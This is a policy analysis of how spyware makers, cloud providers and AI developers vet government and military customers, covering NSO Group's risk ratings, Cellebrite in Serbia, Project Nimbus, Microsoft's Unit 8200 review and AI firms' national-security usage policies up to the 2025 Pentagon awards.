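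NSO Group reported 60 customers in 40 countries, about half of them intelligence agencies, in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021). Under a procedure dating from April 2020, its compliance staff first combine published indices to score the customer's country from 1 to 100. By the time of the company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023), they used nine indices, including Freedom House's ratings, the World Bank's governance indicators and Transparency International's corruption index. Staff then place the proposed deal in a category from A to D, with D the riskiest, based on the product, the type of agency and its mission, and where and for how long it may use the product. The country score and deal category together determine the risk rating.

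| Country score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No engagement |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| Below 25 | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement |

NSO raised the minimum score from 20 to 25 in 2021. It also keeps a list of countries it will not deal with, which had 58 names by 2023.

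At the next stage, staff look more closely at the agency itself. They search the local press, read the country's surveillance law and question the customer, and they may commission a local legal opinion or a report from private investigators. The general counsel then finalizes the rating, and a committee of the chief executive, the head of the client business division and the general counsel decides on the deal. A board committee can veto deals with an elevated risk.

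The customer must also agree in the contract to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, both of which the contract can define, and to obtain whatever warrants its own law requires. It may not target people for their political opinions. It must have a written surveillance procedure that includes approval by an independent oversight authority, and it must investigate complaints and tell NSO about misuse. These terms are much more precise than those of the aircraft agreement that left the State Department unable to find a violation.

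NSO says it rejected about 15% of new Pegasus opportunities in the year to April 2021, and about 10% from 2021 to the end of 2023. The later rejections made up roughly 35% of the value of the deals under consideration, so the company apparently turned away some large customers. It disconnected five customers for misuse between 2016 and mid-2021 and dropped five others over human rights concerns. From January 2021 to the end of 2023, it opened 19 investigations and ended its dealings with six customers.

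All of these figures come from NSO itself. In an open letter, Amnesty International (2021) complained that it was unclear whether NSO's promised audits had begun, or whether an independent auditor would see the necessary information.

NSO Group's figures are also hard to reconcile. In 2021 the company said that allegations of misuse equalled less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. That is a poor measure of misuse, because people whose phones are bugged usually don't know and so can't complain. The terminations suggest a much worse problem. Within three years, NSO cut off six of its roughly 60 customers, or one in ten, because investigators had found possible systematic misuse. Some of the six may have signed up before the 2020 vetting procedure existed, so this figure doesn't precisely measure how often the vetting failed.

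### Pegasus after the vetting

NSO published its first report on 30 June 2021. Less than three weeks later the Pegasus Project, a group of journalists from 17 media organisations working with Amnesty International, began publishing stories based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. The journalists believed that NSO's customers had selected the numbers as of interest, and found that some belonged to reporters, activists and opposition politicians. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was attacked, but Amnesty's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found signs of Pegasus, or of an attempt to install it, on 37.

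That November the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The department said NSO had supplied spyware that foreign governments used to target officials, journalists and activists, among others. NSO was still on a US blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

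WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. A jury awarded punitive damages of $167 million. In October 2025 the judge found this excessive, cut it to $4 million, and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). Meta went back to court in June 2026, saying NSO had broken the order.

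The judge declined to hold NSO in contempt that October. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp relied on one engineer's statement about 23 suspicious accounts and withheld details that might have helped spyware makers avoid detection. The ruling is therefore stronger evidence of how hard it is to prove such attacks in open court than of whether NSO carried them out. WhatsApp's complaint was about the abuse of its own systems, not how NSO chose its customers.

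NSO has been trying to get into the American market. In November 2025 it announced that David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, would become its chairman (Panagiotopoulos 2026, *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*). In January 2026 it published another transparency report, but this one left out how many customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated (Franceschi-Bicchierai 2026, *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*), so outsiders can no longer make even the rough calculation above for recent years.

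New cases have continued to appear. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concludes with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. NSO says that only vetted government agencies can use Pegasus, in which case one of them presumably hacked Đokić.

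The latest allegation, from Poland, concerns NSO's own conduct. Prosecutors there have charged nine people in an investigation of Pegasus surveillance, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk has alleged that NSO had access to the data (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). *Poland’s PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the targets were political opponents. NSO has long denied having such access, and the allegation is new and unproven. It is important for judging the company because NSO has mainly explained its failure to detect abuse by saying that it cannot see what its customers do.

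### Cellebrite cuts off Serbian customers

Cellebrite, which makes the Genesis phone-search tool, is a more encouraging example. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's products to unlock the phones of activists and journalists without authorisation. The company investigated, and on 25 February 2025 announced that it had decided "to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers" (quoted in Amnesty's *Serbia*, 2025).

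Two months is fast by the standards of American arms-transfer investigations, but it was too slow to protect one student activist. Police detained him on 25 December after he tried to attend a ruling-party rally, and Amnesty later found that someone had used Cellebrite's tool on his phone, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025). Amnesty's first report was already public when police detained him. Had Cellebrite followed the State Department's advice and disabled the product while it investigated, it might have prevented that search.

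Cellebrite gave no details of its investigation's findings (heise online, *After Amnesty's accusations*, 2025), so other suppliers could learn little from it about which agencies to avoid. Amnesty International called for a halt to all exports of surveillance and forensic technology to Serbia until the country had independent oversight of their use. This is a useful condition for resuming supply because a supplier can check whether an oversight body exists more easily than whether a police chief's intentions have changed.

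Surveillance of government critics in Serbia continued after the cut-off, as the rector's case shows. An agency that loses one supplier may find another or already have one. But Cellebrite did at least stop contributing to the surveillance, as companies are expected to do under the UN principles.

Amnesty could prove its case because the phones still had traces of the tool on them when their owners got them back. An AI model searching a copy of the data on a police server would leave no traces on the phone. AI developers should therefore expect outsiders to catch much less misuse than they did in Serbia.

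### What the rules require in 2026

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | 2011 | Voluntary for companies | States and all companies |
| State Department guidance | 2020 | Voluntary | US companies selling products with surveillance capabilities |
| EU dual-use regulation | 2021 | Binding | Exporters from the EU |
| Pall Mall Process code of practice | 2025 | Voluntary | States |
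| OECD guidance on AI | 2026 | Voluntary | Companies that develop or use AI |

Only the EU regulation creates legal duties for a supplier. An exporter needs a licence for surveillance products on the EU's control list. It must also tell the national authority if it knows from its own due diligence that a buyer intends to use an unlisted product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The authority then decides whether to require a licence. This part of the regulation covers items specially designed for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose AI model probably falls outside it, even if the ministry buying the model plans to use it for that purpose.

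Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for the trade in commercial hacking tools. Its code of practice, published in April 2025, sets out what governments should do as regulators and customers. NSO has advertised its participation in the process, and campaigners accuse spyware makers of using such initiatives to launder their reputations, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. Participation is not evidence that a supplier vets its customers well.

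The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published guidance on due diligence for AI in February 2026. Its six steps run from adopting a policy to providing remedies for harm (Bradley, 2026, *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD’s New Guidance*). The campaign group OECD Watch, which had lobbied for stronger wording, says in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final text fails to identify many of the risks from AI. A developer can use the six steps to organise its work. The State Department's 2020 list is a better starting point for questions to put to an interior ministry, because officials wrote it with foreign governments in mind.

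### Why the vetting failed

NSO's country score was a weak test. Poland bought Pegasus before the company had a scoring system, but the system would hardly have stopped the sale. As an EU member with contested elections and a lively press, Poland would almost certainly have scored well above 25. The risk depended on who ran the agency and whether the judges approving its requests knew what they were approving. A good score also doesn't mean that victims can find out what happened. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that European governments have responded to victims with claims of national security and years of litigation.

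The wrong test explains only part of the failure, because NSO's reports list the main dangers quite accurately, including surveillance without independent approval and the targeting of journalists and lawyers. But when NSO found such a danger, it often relied on the customer's promises to reduce it. These promises are weak protection, since a security service willing to spy on an opposition politician will also sign a false declaration. For moderate and elevated risks, NSO could choose from measures such as extra contract clauses, periodic declarations by the customer and human rights training. The list also included on-site audits and technical limits, which are stronger, but NSO did not publish how often it used them.

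The effect of money is harder to judge, because the published figures do not show whether it decided any particular case. NSO Group said it had lost more than $100 million in revenue from terminations by 2021, and it reported another $57 million in its second report. Those sums could show that the company was sincere, or how strong its incentive was to overlook misuse. People with a commercial interest were also among those who decided on sales or oversaw the decisions. The head of the client business division was one of the three people deciding, and in 2021 the board committee above them included a founding partner and a senior adviser of Novalpina, the investment firm that backed NSO.

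NSO had only a limited view of how customers used Pegasus, partly by choice. NSO says the system keeps a log of each operator's activity, including the phones targeted, which the customer cannot alter. But NSO reads the log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission. In 2021 it said that refusing to cooperate "shall lead to immediate suspension", but by 2023 it said only that refusal "can result in" suspension. NSO also has a "kill switch" that shuts down a customer's whole system remotely. Anthropic has neither a log of this kind nor a kill switch for the Claude models it supplies to the Pentagon.

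NSO's investigations depended mostly on reports from outsiders. In 2020 it looked into 12 reports of misuse, 11 of which came from external whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups. It dropped seven of the 12 because it lacked enough information or the report clearly had nothing to do with its product. NSO presumably did not read the logs of customers whom nobody had accused.

The customers had a fair reason to keep NSO from seeing whom they were targeting. An intelligence service following a terrorist cell should not have to reveal its targets to a foreign company, and a company that could read every target list would attract spies. A supplier can instead make it a condition of supply that someone else regularly reviews the logs, such as an inspector general or a judge with the right clearance. It would need to agree this with the agency before the first delivery, while the agency still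 wants something from it.

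## Cloud contracts: what providers may forbid, see and stop (2018 to 2026)

In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. Google's managers defended the contract at first but then decided not to renew it, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google also published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was the first prominent attempt by a large cloud provider to limit military use of its technology. Google removed the pledge in February 2025.

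Google could refuse to continue with Maven because it knew what the project was for. Cloud providers know much less about most of their sales, because they rent out storage, computing power and ready-made AI tools and the customer decides how to use them. If our interior ministry rents storage and a transcription service, it may build a surveillance system within a week without anyone at the provider working on it. The provider's principles don't bind the ministry, so the provider's power to object depends on the contract.

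### The standard terms

Cloud providers often revise their published standard terms. Google changed its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do, on 13 October 2025 (Google, 2025) and again on 9 February 2026 (Google, 2026). It has since replaced the February version.

The table compares the three largest providers' terms. The Microsoft entries follow the company's own descriptions in Microsoft (2025) and in its June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Amazon's entry on forbidden uses comes from The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republished an October 2025 investigation by the magazine +972, the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian.

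| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Violating others' legal rights; causing "serious harm" (October 2025) | Harming people or organisations (May 2025); mass surveillance of civilians (June 2026) | Violating others' legal rights; illegal activity, including violence; "invasive" purposes (October 2025) |
| Suspension | Clause 4 of the Customer Agreement (January 2026) | Used in September 2025 against some of one customer's subscriptions | Section 3.6 covers enforcement of the use policy (since February 2023) |
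| Customer's data | The customer controls and secures its own data (January 2026) | Microsoft did not open the customer's content to investigate misuse (2025) | Section 5.2 protects it (revised February 2023) |
| Governments | Special clause on US government rights (revised September 2025) | Israel's defence ministry bought on standard terms | Israel's government set "adjusted" terms, for Google and Amazon alike |

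Amazon and Google ban customers from violating legal rights, but a government customer can change the law that defines those rights. Google's ban on violence has a similar gap because its October 2025 wording lists violence as an example of illegal activity. An army could argue that the ban doesn't cover a lawful air strike. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians is firmer because it applies even if the customer's own law permits the surveillance.

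All three providers can suspend a customer. Google's list of changes for February 2023 includes new terms for enforcing its use policy. AWS (2026) includes suspension among the clauses that apply directly between it and the buyer in its terms for British public buyers. ConductAtlas' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), a record from a service that tracks such documents, lists one of Amazon's provisions under suspension and termination without notice.

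Providers seem to have written these powers mainly to deal with fraudsters and spammers. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) records a change to Google's terms, dated 3 September, on "Customer Malfeasance", which means bad faith, dishonesty, or dodging fees and usage limits. Google may bill a customer who does any of these for the full month.

Audit rights in cloud contracts usually favour the customer. A bank or a ministry can check how the provider protects its data, while the provider promises not to access that data. Providers therefore have little ability to find out whether they should stop serving a customer, although their power to do so is fairly strong.

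Google's use policy covers resellers and forbids customers from letting third parties break it, but the Terms of Service from October (Google, 2025) deal separately with anyone who buys through an unaffiliated reseller. When a service is resold, Google's rules may apply to the final user without Google knowing who that user is.

Governments sometimes get different terms from other customers. Amazon's terms for American agencies differ little. AWS's *Recent changes* records a September 2025 revision stating that AWS provides "commercial services" as federal procurement rules define them, and agencies generally buy such services on terms close to those other customers get. The main agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, is public (AWS 2026). Other governments negotiate in private. An AI developer that sells through a cloud provider should therefore ask to see the provider's contract with the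 agency, because the policy on the provider's website may not apply.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply Israel's government and army with cloud computing and AI. Google had assessed the risks beforehand, and its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that customers such as the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency could use Google's services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The New York Times obtained the documents containing these warnings, and Deccan Herald republished its report as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*.

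An internal Google report from January 2021 also predicted that the company would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, advised Google to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military.

The same report estimated that a new Israeli data centre, which would serve private companies as well as the state, could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. Google took the contract. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry, had access to Google Cloud's full set of AI tools.

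The due diligence found the main risk, but the contract left Google little room to act on it. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a company lawyer who told executives in December 2020 that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract". The lawyer warned that Israel could change the terms on its own and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. According to an overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement site, only the "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. Israel's finance ministry keeps those terms confidential.

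More of the terms became public in October 2025, after The Guardian obtained leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to The Wire, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. A company that imposed such restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as it likes, provided it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

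Under another clause, if a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must signal this to Israel with a payment. The amount depends on the telephone code of the court's country, so an American order (+1) means 1,000 shekels and an Italian one (+39) means 3,900. If that amount would reveal too much, the company pays 100,000 shekels instead. Israeli officials noted that these demands might conflict with American law.

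Google replied that it had been "very clear" about the contract and the policies governing it, and called any suggestion of illegal activity false. It would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon's spokesperson said it has no processes for getting around its obligations to keep binding orders confidential, and no "visibility" into what its customers run. The finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law, and declined to discuss the terms. The digital rights group EFF says Amazon never acknowledged its request for more openness.

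Google says that Israeli ministries agreed to follow its acceptable use policy, and they may well have. But according to a second internal report, from after Google won the bid, Israel's requirements prevail wherever they conflict with Google's terms. In the same report, the risk of a breach was rated relatively low because the Israeli government "should not be posting harmful content itself". That is a strange way to assess a defence ministry, though it would be reasonable for a web-hosting customer.

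Israel had a legitimate reason to want strong terms. A state that moves its tax records and hospital systems to a foreign company's servers needs to know that they won't be switched off because of a shareholder vote or a protest in Seattle. Israeli officials worried about this, according to the leaked documents. However, the terms also protect the army and the security agency. A narrower clause could have guaranteed the civilian services while letting the companies withdraw particular tools from particular units, though Israel might then have given the contract to a more accommodating company. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

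Under the Nimbus terms, Israeli law is almost the only limit on how the Israeli government may use the services. The terms resemble the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon later sought from AI developers, and that Google accepted in 2026 for its Gemini models on classified networks.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold to Israel's defence ministry under its standard terms, so it kept the power that Google and Amazon had reportedly given up. By early 2025, journalists were reporting that the Israeli army relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud and AI services in Gaza, and Microsoft employees were protesting. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

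On 15 May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that the reviews did not cover how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds, because it could not see either.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked company documents.

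According to the magazine, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate area within Azure. Company engineers then worked with the unit almost daily. The unit had previously been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and with Azure it aimed for "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, although some of it may have belonged to other units. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the system had also saved Israeli lives by helping to stop attacks. One officer said the recordings were also used to find an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good reason.

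Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The Israeli army said it complies with international law. It later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found next.

On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, under the law firm Covington & Burling. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open any of the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the company's president told employees on 25 September that the evidence supported elements of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.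 Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

Microsoft has not publicly explained why its first review missed this. Both reviews relied on company documents, and the second found evidence within weeks. The most likely explanation is that the second team knew what to look for from the Guardian's report, whose allegations Microsoft described as "additional and precise". The first team had the much vaguer task of checking whether anything was wrong in a large and secretive customer's account.

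The company also acted on circumstantial evidence, without proof of what the files contained, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. This standard of evidence is close to the Leahy laws' "credible information", and is probably the best a provider can meet if it won't read the data.

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a story on SecurityWeek, that the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. Officials have a reason to play down the effect, but the army did control hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not say how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them.

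Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the data went from a provider that could suspend the service to one whose contract reportedly forbids suspension. One provider's enforcement may therefore achieve little when a competitor has given up the right to suspend service.

### What Microsoft reported in 2026

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation. The Israeli newspaper Globes, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance division had also left and that Microsoft France would run the business for the time being. Microsoft had looked into whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.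 If it wasn't, that could help explain why the first review failed, but Microsoft has not said so publicly.

Microsoft announced the end of its inquiry on 4 June. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings were the same as in September. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported new controls on work with national security agencies. There were five:

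- a stronger review before Microsoft signs national security contracts;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from certain foreign governments;
- periodic reviews of policies on acceptable use and national security, for example after a conflict begins or the scope of a project changes;
- more guidance for staff on what the use policies mean in practice;
- an anonymous channel, called Trusted Technology Review, for employees who suspect misuse.

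Some of this remains vague. On the first measure, The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying only that a team "is developing ways to efficiently apply" the existing process. Microsoft has not published the questions it will ask a defence ministry or the answers that would lead it to refuse. It promises to reconsider what should trigger more due diligence, but it has not said that anyone will check how a customer uses the cloud after signing.

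Oversight of clearances is the most interesting item because it concerns a problem that asking the customer better questions would not solve. One intelligence source told +972 that executives of the Israeli subsidiary had a fair idea of what the unit was storing. The unit had told them that it was out of server space and that the files were audio, and the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Some engineers on the project were veterans of the unit.

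Employees with a foreign security clearance may be unable to tell their own head office what they know. For Nimbus, Google planned a team of cleared Israeli nationals who would receive information they could not share with the company. Such a team makes it easier to serve a secretive customer, but it can leave the people who review the customer knowing less than their cleared colleagues.

In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice organisation, asks Microsoft to report on whether its human rights due diligence works. IPJC notes that the Guardian, not Microsoft's own process, identified the misuse. It slightly overstates its case by saying that Microsoft confirmed the newspaper's claims, since the company confirmed only elements of them, but its main criticism stands. According to The Decoder, the storage reportedly began in 2022, so Microsoft hosted the recordings for about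 three years before it acted.

Microsoft remains a supplier to the ministry. Many agreements, such as those for Windows and Office, continued, and Globes reports that the ministry wants to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale. Cutting off a customer may also have unplanned consequences. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October that the restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, in which six recordings are evidence. The report is thin, but the difficulty is plausible. Before disabling storage, a provider should work out how courts and investigators will access the data in it.

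### Confidentiality and misuse

Customers are right to demand that a cloud provider stay out of their files. If Microsoft searched a customer's files whenever a newspaper accused that customer of wrongdoing, hospitals, banks and opposition parties would have to worry too. Foreign governments already have reason to be cautious, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel American providers to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. A provider that routinely read customers' files would be a more tempting target for such orders, and for spies.

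The same promise protected Unit 8200. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those sources were willing to break a confidence, and a supplier can't count on such people. Companies also tend to discourage them. A former Google employee told Nolan that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. The closures presumably also made it harder for staff to notice that a colleague's project looked wrong. Microsoft's anonymous channel is an inexpensive attempt to hear from people willing to break a confidence before a journalist does.

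A provider can learn how a customer uses its cloud without reading the customer's data. Microsoft knew how much storage the ministry used, in which country, and which AI services it bought. None of these facts is suspicious alone. A film archive, for example, can need as much storage as an army. But when an intelligence agency stores an enormous volume of audio abroad and also buys transcription or translation, the provider has reason to ask what the recordings are. The contract could say that the provider will ask about such combinations and may suspend the service if the customer won't answer.

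Suppliers of AI models can see more of how a customer uses their service than suppliers of storage can, because a user has to tell a model what to do. If our interior ministry asks a model to summarise the calls of everyone in a town, the request reveals far more than the ministry's storage bill, and an automated filter can flag it before any employee reads it. A government customer can negotiate away this visibility, just as Israel reportedly negotiated away its suppliers' power to restrict how it used their services. Before signing, the developer needs to settle who will examine a flagged request and whether the developer can stop the service based on what that person finds.

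## The first national-security policies of AI developers (2024 and 2025)

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", so the company had little need to vet military customers. It then rewrote the policy without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version forbade users to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military.

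An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, of the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new wording put legality ahead of safety. Much weapons work is legal, so a policy based on legality permits much more than the old ban did. But the old ban was crude, covering an army's payroll as well as its targeting, and in 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it.

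Without the ban, OpenAI needed a way to choose among military customers. On 24 October, OpenAI (2024) announced that its Product Policy and National Security teams would lead a formal review of each potential use against its usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Under accountability, it wrote that government uses should be subject to oversight, but it did not say whose. Because the teams were reviewing uses, they could approve a translation tool for an agency without asking how the agency had treated the people whose messages it translated the year before.

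Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker. Anduril's announcement (2024) promised "robust oversight" and said that the technology would protect US military personnel. OpenAI had still had a general ban on military use less than eleven months earlier.

Anthropic kept its general restrictions and wrote exceptions to them. In June 2024 it said that "carefully selected government agencies" could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. The restrictions on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models at the company's second safety level, so a more dangerous model would have required a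 new decision. Anthropic did not explain how it selected the agencies.

### One sentence in Anthropic's usage policy

The exceptions rest on one sentence in Anthropic's general rules, the *Usage Policy* (2024). It allows the company to sign contracts with some public agencies in which the restrictions are fitted to the agency's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that those restrictions, together with the safeguards in place, are "adequate" to limit the harms that the policy is meant to prevent. The sentence was unchanged in the policy as of late 2026.

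This leaves nearly every decision to Anthropic. The company has to consider the agency's mission and legal authorities, but not whether the agency obeys the law or who would notice if it didn't. A secret police force also has a public mission and usually very broad legal authorities, so tailoring the restrictions to them could leave it with few restrictions. Only Anthropic's judgment of what is "adequate" prevents that, and the policy gives no criteria for this judgment. It also doesn't name a decision-maker, require the company to publish anything, or list any restriction that a contract may not relax.

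The weapons and cyber limits that Anthropic described in June 2024 therefore applied only to its contracts at the time. By early 2026, according to AI Spectrum India, defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations as well as intelligence analysis, which suggests the exceptions had grown.

This much discretion can be defended, because a fixed list written in 2024 would have missed many later uses, and a company that negotiates each contract can ask for safeguards in return. Anthropic's terms for US agencies that buy through a reseller also require those agencies to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. A supplier could base proper due diligence on that clause, at least where secrecy rules let the agency answer.

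Our interior ministry would need such a contract for its phone-search tool. Anthropic's current policy forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data", and gives monitoring in police investigations as an example. The ministry could probably search a burglary victim's phone with the victim's consent, because the policy allows analysis that people have consented to. Whether it could search a suspect's or an activist's phone would depend on how Anthropic applied this ban.

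### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models and run them on their own machines. Its acceptable use policy barred military, warfare and espionage uses, NDTV reports, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. It also made Llama available to similar bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Meta was in effect selecting these customers by whether their country belonged to the alliance.

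Much of the supply went through integrators. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 companies that would bring Llama to American agencies. Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that it was up to countries to use AI ethically and lawfully in national security. This was at least candid, because Meta cannot see what an agency does with a downloaded model or take the model back. It has the same problem if an army outside the five countries downloads Llama in breach of the policy.

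Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). The two executives who announced the new principles wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025).

Google's *AI Principles* now promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with international law and human rights. The due diligence concerns how Google develops and deploys AI, and the principles contain no test for a government customer. A letter from Senator Markey's office called the new language vague, which is fair, because it is hard to think of a contract that would plainly break it. An outsider could have shown that a contract for targeting software broke the old pledge. However, that pledge had not stopped Google from taking Project Nimbus.

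Elon Musk's company xAI had no military ban to remove. Its policy, in force from January 2025, let people use its models as they liked if they were "a good human", obeyed the law and did no harm (xAI, 2025). The policy listed espionage among illegal activities. In July, xAI opened its products to every US federal department, agency and office, offered them to state and local governments, and advertised custom models for national security (xAI, 2025). The announcement didn't mention vetting.

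The June 2025 version of xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* for federal buyers lets the company suspend an agency immediately if the agency's use raises suspicion of misuse or illegal activity. However, xAI must keep performing the contract during a formal dispute, so an agency that contests a suspension could argue that its service should be restored while the dispute continues. The data-protection addendum states that xAI "is not responsible for monitoring your compliance with applicable laws".

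The table puts the same five questions to each policy.

| Policy | Does it examine the agency? | Does it mention oversight or legal authority? | Who decides? | Is the decision published? | Can the company withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Mainly the use | Oversight, in general terms | Two internal teams lead the review | No commitment to publish | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Yes, by unstated criteria | Legal authority | Anthropic | Permitted uses, but not the agencies | Yes, by suspending or ending access |
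| Meta, November 2024 | Only its country | Leaves legality to the country | Meta picks countries; integrators deal with many agencies | Countries and integrators | Not from copies already downloaded |
| Google, February 2025 | No | International law and human rights, in general terms | Not stated | No commitment to publish | Not stated |
| xAI, mid-2025 | No | The customer must obey the law | xAI | No commitment to publish | Yes, on suspicion, with limits during disputes |

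Only Anthropic claimed to select individual agencies, and outsiders could not check how it chose them. None of the five policies committed a developer to finding out whether an agency's oversight body worked or whether its records would allow an audit. The State Department's 2020 guidance had advised surveillance suppliers to look into courts and oversight in more detail than any of the five policies did.

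### The July 2025 awards and the dispute over policing

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each award allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not guarantee that amount. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for a range of military missions.

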